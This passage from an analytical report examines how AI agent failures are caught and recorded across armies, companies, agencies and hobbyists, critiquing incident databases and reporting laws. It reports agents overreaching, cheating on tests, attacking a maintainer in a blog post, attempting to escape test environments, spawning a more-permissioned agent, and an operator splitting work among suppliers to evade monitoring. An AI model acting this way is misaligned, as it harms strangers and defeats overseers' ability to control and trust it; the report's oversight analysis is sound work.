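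The 30% may also be an average of different rates for different victims. Suppose half of the failures hurt owners, who catch 55% of them, and half hurt strangers, who have no access to the agent and catch only 5%. The average is still 30%, but strangers bear about two-thirds of the harm, assuming the average loss is the same for both groups.

Shared flaws are harder to handle because they make many agents misbehave at once. If 0.1% of the 100,000 agents misbehave each day independently of one another, the people who run websites and free software projects face about 100 misbehaving agents a day. If the agents instead normally behave well, but a bad update affects 10% of them for one day in every 100, the average is still 100 a day. But 10,000 arrive together, and volunteers like Shambaugh could not read all their submissions.

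The assumption that a private person can do only small damage is also getting weaker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received them. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Researchers had asked for these attacks, so the test doesn't show whether the model would produce them unprompted. But a hobbyist's agent with the same abilities could cause a loss far above $20 if it overreached.

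### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a general capabilities index and counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model.

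Open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

It is less clear whether the lag is shrinking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months for two recent models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's later figure, from different tests, is at the upper end of the new range. For general capabilities, Epoch AI estimated a lag of about three months in October 2025 and later found an average of four months since January 2026. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the gap "resets every release cycle", which seems a better description than a steady decline.

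A shrinking lag would matter because, for most of that time, people outside the developers can use a model that capable only by renting it. Suppliers can watch how the model fails and fix or withdraw it, and the people who write agent programs can add limits. After that, anyone can download a comparable model that no supplier can recall. OpenAI could stop all use of its research model after the Hugging Face attack, but no company could do that with a model that thousands of people had already copied. If the lag fell from six months to two, it would cut the time to prepare by two thirds.

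Hobbyists with ordinary equipment have to wait longer for the same capabilities. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, although a hobbyist can rent a server to run them. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models' performance within a year.

Open-weight models don't necessarily behave worse than closed ones. Of the twelve models in Unfinished-Bench, GLM-5.3 broke the fewest documented rules, and gpt-oss-120b, which is also open-weight, broke the most. However, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 cheated and violated instructions in its tests. A hobbyist who chose GLM-5.3 for its good record in one experiment could still have trouble with it elsewhere.

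The larger difference is that no laboratory can enforce safeguards on a model once people have downloaded it, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out. The article reports that GLM-5.2, an earlier version, refused none of the hazardous cybersecurity and biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, a nonprofit. Refusing hazardous tasks would not have helped Yue, though, because her request was harmless.

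### Who else can catch the failures

*Project maintainers* are often the first outsiders to deal with a hobbyist's agent. Shambaugh's rule kept the agent's code out of matplotlib, and another maintainer refused malicious code from an agent in AISI's test. But maintainers control only their own projects, and Shambaugh could not stop the agent from publishing a post elsewhere. The work also falls on volunteers, who get nothing in return for supervising other people's agents.

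*Platform hosts* can do more. MJ Rathbun's blog had a GitHub address, so GitHub hosted both the agent's account and its attack on Shambaugh, and could have suspended both. (Shambaugh asked GitHub to keep the account up as a public record.) But a platform usually needs someone to report the problem first, and an operator can open a new account. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identify themselves, let others trace them to a responsible owner, and require platforms to enforce this. Tracing every account would threaten people who have good reasons to contribute anonymously. A narrower rule could apply only to accounts declared as agents, and require the owner to give the platform a private contact who can switch the agent off. That would cover careless owners, but not those who pass their agents off as people.

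*Model suppliers* can refuse or report dangerous requests only if the hobbyist rents from them, and a hobbyist can divide the work among several suppliers. MJ Rathbun's operator switched among several companies' models so that no company could see everything the agent did. This hid the agent's overall behavior, but if a rented model wrote the attack, one supplier's servers still handled the whole text. A supplier could reasonably check for long posts attacking a named private person, though it would have to avoid blocking ordinary criticism.

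*Safe defaults* in the agent program could reach the most people, because many owners never change them. Some smaller alternatives to OpenClaw run everything in containers, which isolate the agent from the rest of the computer. This protects the owner's files but not a connected inbox, and it does little to protect strangers. MJ Rathbun ran on an isolated virtual machine, which protected its operator well but did not protect Shambaugh.

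Agents also commonly ask for approval by default. Willison found in February 2026 that a new feature for controlling Claude Code from a phone required the user to approve every new action. People readily approve such requests, so limits that work without the owner's attention seem more promising. Scientific American mentioned one person who planned to give an agent a prepaid card with a $100 limit, which caps losses on the card however the model behaves. A program could similarly limit how many emails an agent can delete in an hour, or how many strangers it can contact in a day.

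The security writer Dania Durnas, whom Shambaugh quotes, thinks making OpenClaw fully safe is a lost cause because "it's only useful when it's dangerous." She is right that an agent with no access to anything is little more than a chatbot. But Yue could have had the same help with her inbox from a program that kept her instruction outside the text it compressed and cut off the agent's tools as soon as she sent "stop". Someone in Yue's position would have good reason to keep such limits, though an operator who wants an unrestrained agent can remove them from open-source software.

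## What incident records can show about the four settings

Scott Shambaugh had a blog and a good understanding of AI agents, so the attack on him is unusually well documented. Most people whose agents misbehave tell nobody. Public databases of AI incidents might seem to show whether agents fail more often in private hands than in an army or a company. But a database contains only the failures that someone notices, makes public and classifies as AI incidents. If *r* is the share of failures that get that far, then in the terms of the harm formula

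**recorded incidents = N × f × r**

Suppose agents fail 1,000 times in an army and 1,000 times among hobbyists. If 1 in 500 of the army's failures becomes public and hobbyists post about 1 in 20 of theirs, a database will show 2 military incidents and about 50 private ones.

The number of actions, *N*, is rarely public either. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps. These included failed attempts and tests meant to provoke misbehavior, and most were not known to have harmed anyone. The companies also do at least hundreds of thousands of test runs. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in which it could not otherwise solve the task. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

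The total can still matter to the company that has it. That month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

### What each setting reveals

| Setting | How failures usually become public | What tends to stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces | Journalists, satellite images and leaks | Failures in classified work that leave no visible damage |
| Companies | Victims, outside researchers, lawsuits and the companies' own reports | Failures that no outsider notices |
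| Government agencies | Courts, auditors and inquiries, often years later | Errors that people pay for without appealing |
| Hobbyists | Posts by owners or victims | Small losses, and harm to strangers who can't trace the agent |

These differences affect both whether and when an incident appears in the records. Almost nine months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had still not released its full investigation, and Robodebt ran for four years before a court case ended it. If a benefits agency began making a similar mistake with a language model today, the mistake might not appear in any database until 2030, so a low count for agencies in 2026 is weak evidence that they use AI safely.

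Some incidents can't be assigned to a setting. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a public log of agent activity on the internet, includes a possible case of agents searching historical newspapers through another website. The entry lists both the model and its operator as unknown.

### One strike in several entries

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news reports and classifies them automatically. It distinguishes incidents, in which AI has contributed to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. AI writes the summaries, and the monitor warns readers not to report them as the OECD's official views. At least four entries cover the Minab school strike, and a fifth appears to:

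- *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* attributes the strike to an error by a military AI system, "reportedly Claude", and gives 165–180 deaths.
- *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* attributes it partly to Maven's recommendations and gives more than 175 deaths.
- *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* also names Maven but gives no death toll.
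- *Anthropic's Claude AI Implicated in Deadly Iranian School Attack* (2026) names Claude and gives about 120 deaths, all of children.
- *US Military AI Use Causes Civilian Casualties and Raises Global Security Risks* (2026) mentions an "AI-enabled target recognition error" that killed more than 160 civilians, in an entry that is also about clearing naval mines.

Five entries describe the same strike, so counting entries would count it five times. Adding up their death tolls would give about 620, roughly four times the 157 people investigators have identified.

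The entry on Claude's supposed targeting error also has the wrong classification. Its summary describes a fatal strike, but the monitor labels it a hazard on the grounds that no harm has occurred. Only one of the six attached articles describes the strike. The others are mostly about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and the label seems to come from them. A researcher would find the entry only by including hazards in the search, even though the strike killed at least 165 people.

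Other entries cover the wider air campaign, and they also differ on Claude's role. *AI-Powered Airstrikes Accelerate Lethal Decision-Making in Iran Conflict* (2026) describes Claude as automating the planning and execution of about 900 strikes, while *US Uses Anthropic AI in Lethal Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) calls its role unclear. *AI Systems Used in US and Israeli Military Operations Cause Lethal Harm* (2026) combines Iran and Gaza in a single record.

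Investigative reporting gives little support to the idea that Claude caused the Minab strike. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says that, contrary to early reports, a chatbot like Claude apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target. The Asser Institute, which studies international law, takes a similar view in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* and considers human error the key factor.

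The phrase "algorithmic recommendations" oversimplifies Maven's part. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relays American reporting that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or identifying flaws in it. If both accounts are right, the staff were relying on a check that nobody had agreed to provide. That is a failure of oversight, but the label "AI targeting error" would lead a researcher to record it as a model failure.

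The AI Incident Database covers the strike better. Its one entry, *Incident 1492*, reports that the military used Maven in the campaign and that outdated data may have been to blame, but it does not name either system as the cause.

The OECD's monitor can also list many events as a single entry. *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is one entry for a study that found nearly 700 cases, mostly outside the military. Counting entries would therefore give five military failures for every one elsewhere, although the sources describe one strike and about 700 other events. A researcher can correct the count by hand for a strike reported around the world. Doing so for thousands of minor failures without names or dates is much harder, so the monitor is more useful for finding news coverage than for counting events.

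### METR's catalog

METR's catalog of agents acting against their users' intentions avoids much of this duplication because it records individual incidents. But all 44 come from METR's tests of developers' models or from the developers themselves, so they can't support a comparison of the four settings:

- 18 come from METR's own tests of models' capabilities.
- 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. Of these, 13 concern Claude Mythos Preview, 7 concern Claude Opus 4.7 and 1 concerns Claude Opus 4.6.
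- 3 come from an OpenAI blog post.
- 2 come from companies that shared them anonymously.

The catalog has seven times as many incidents from Anthropic's models as from OpenAI's, but these counts don't measure how often the models misbehave. It is more likely that Anthropic's reports describe more incidents in enough detail for METR to use. If customers or regulators treated the catalog as a ranking, a company could improve its position by publishing less.

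METR also selected which cases from its own tests to include. It judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating, but included only those that seemed most interesting after a quick review. Including all of them would have nearly tripled the size of the catalog.

The grading is more useful for comparing institutions, because a benefits agency or an army could use the same scale. METR (2026) scores overreach by how far an agent *knowingly* went beyond what the user intended, and deception by what it did to avoid detection. Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. At the bottom, an agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists people actively investigating it or trying to shut it down.

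Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier, including those from its own system card, which could introduce bias. Many public accounts also contain too little information for anyone to grade the incidents confidently.

METR found that routine monitoring could have caught every case, but this is only partly reassuring because METR can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or withheld. If an agent had successfully erased the evidence of what it did, nobody would have known to include the incident.

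### The 698 scheming-related incidents

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organization, looked for failures that official reports and news stories miss. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched the social network X in four steps:

1. They collected 3,391,950 posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026. Each mentioned AI, included words suggesting scheming or alarm, and had an image or a link to a chat.
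2. A cheap language model removed 94.6% of the posts and left 183,420. The researchers had told it to keep doubtful ones.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining posts from 0 to 9 on the strength of the evidence, and 895 scored at least 5.
4. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

The study calls the 183,420 posts transcripts, but many only passed a loose filter. Dividing 698 by 183,420 gives 0.4%, but this is not the rate at which AI systems scheme, because the study does not count interactions in which nothing went wrong.

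Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. Posts that passed the filter rose only 1.7-fold, and negative posts about AI in general rose 1.3-fold, so a general increase in complaints doesn't explain all of the growth. But OpenClaw and several stronger models came out in the same months. If people used agents three times as much and became 1.6 times as likely to post evidence of a failure, the count would rise 4.8-fold even if the agents' failure rate stayed the same. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations.

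The total also depends heavily on the researchers' threshold. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the minimum. A threshold of 6 would leave 182 incidents, and a threshold of 7 only 30. When the researchers checked the scoring on 52 test posts, Claude's agreement with the human consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and the two human reviewers' agreement with each other was 0.70. This shows that Claude read the posts much as the reviewers did, but neither Claude nor the reviewers could always detect a faked screenshot or know what the user had left out.

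"Scheming-related" is also a broad category that includes acting openly against a user's wishes. Many of the cases would count as overreach or concealment under this report's definitions. The highest score, an 8, went to MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh. The study also cites the deletion of Grigorev's course platform as an example of the harm, though he says it was mainly his own mistake. The researchers say that limited ability might better explain the more severe harms. In an opinion piece, Bordoloi argues that the study relies more on its language than on its data. That is a fair criticism of the word "scheming", but not a reason to dismiss the incidents. In one, a Gemini agent that was only allowed to plan reportedly started a second agent with permission to make changes.

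The study is best at showing that behavior seen in experiments also happens in ordinary use. It reveals little about the four settings because X has many technology professionals and AI enthusiasts, employees often can't share their work, and soldiers can't post screenshots from a classified network.

### Who has to report

A legal duty to report could make incident records less dependent on publicity. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Nolan gives the deadline as 15 days, or two days for the most severe incidents.

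The public may learn little from such a report, as the case of OpenAI's agents on the German wiki shows. On September 7, 2026, three days after outside researchers exposed the incident, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI but would not say when. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline without knowing that date and the date on which the company understood what had happened. It is also unclear whether the incident was serious enough for the deadline to apply.

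No American law required OpenAI to disclose the incident, according to Nolan. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told her that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI about similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company refused to answer.

Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley planned a bill that autumn to make technology firms liable for attacks by AI agents. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), METR's president told the same hearing that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have done. These aims can conflict, because liability gives a company more reason to prevent an attack but also more reason to keep quiet about one that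 nobody has noticed. A liability law would therefore work better alongside a duty to report.

The other settings have even fewer obligations. The AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Article 55 applies to the company that provides a model, so it does not require a hobbyist, or a benefits agency that rents the model, to report anything.

### What a sound comparison would need

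Institutions would have to agree on what counts as a failure. METR counts only steps an agent took knowingly, so it might exclude the incident with Summer Yue's inbox if the agent had lost her instruction. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list what appears to be the same incident as an example of misalignment.

They would also have to count what their agents do, including when nothing goes wrong. Even then, comparing rates can mislead if some agents have more opportunities to cause harm than others. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about 1 in 47,000. The UK AI Security Institute found improper actions in 10 of 122 runs of one exercise, or about 1 in 12. The institute's rate is almost 4,000 times as high, but it deliberately gave its agents open internet access, while most of Anthropic's runs probably offered no route to outside systems. A better comparison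 would include only runs in which an agent could have reached the internet.

Detection time matters because agents work quickly. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, or nearly 300 an hour, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week to realize its models were responsible. Average detection times will be underestimates because they leave out failures nobody has found yet. The underestimate is probably largest for government agencies, where some errors take years to surface.

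Institutions could learn more from near misses and serious accidents together than from serious accidents alone, but outsiders seldom see near misses. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point to aviation, where reports of near misses can reveal a hazard before it causes a crash. American pilots and air traffic controllers can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, though not for accidents or crimes.

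The system depends on pilots trusting NASA and having a license to protect. A similar system could suit engineers at AI companies and clerks at benefits agencies, who might otherwise fear for their jobs. An army could run one internally. Hobbyists would probably make little use of such a system, because they rarely face a penalty that anyone could waive. Their agent programs could instead send an automatic report, with the owner's permission, whenever a safeguard blocks an action.

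Voluntary reports would still not provide rates, in aviation or in AI, because nobody knows how many people stay silent. Institutions could measure part of the difference by planting the same harmless failures in the work of an army office, a company, a benefits agency and a group of volunteers at home. The share of failures each group stopped, and how long it took, would give an estimate of *c* that did not depend on publicity. An army could run the test on a classified network and publish only the percentages.
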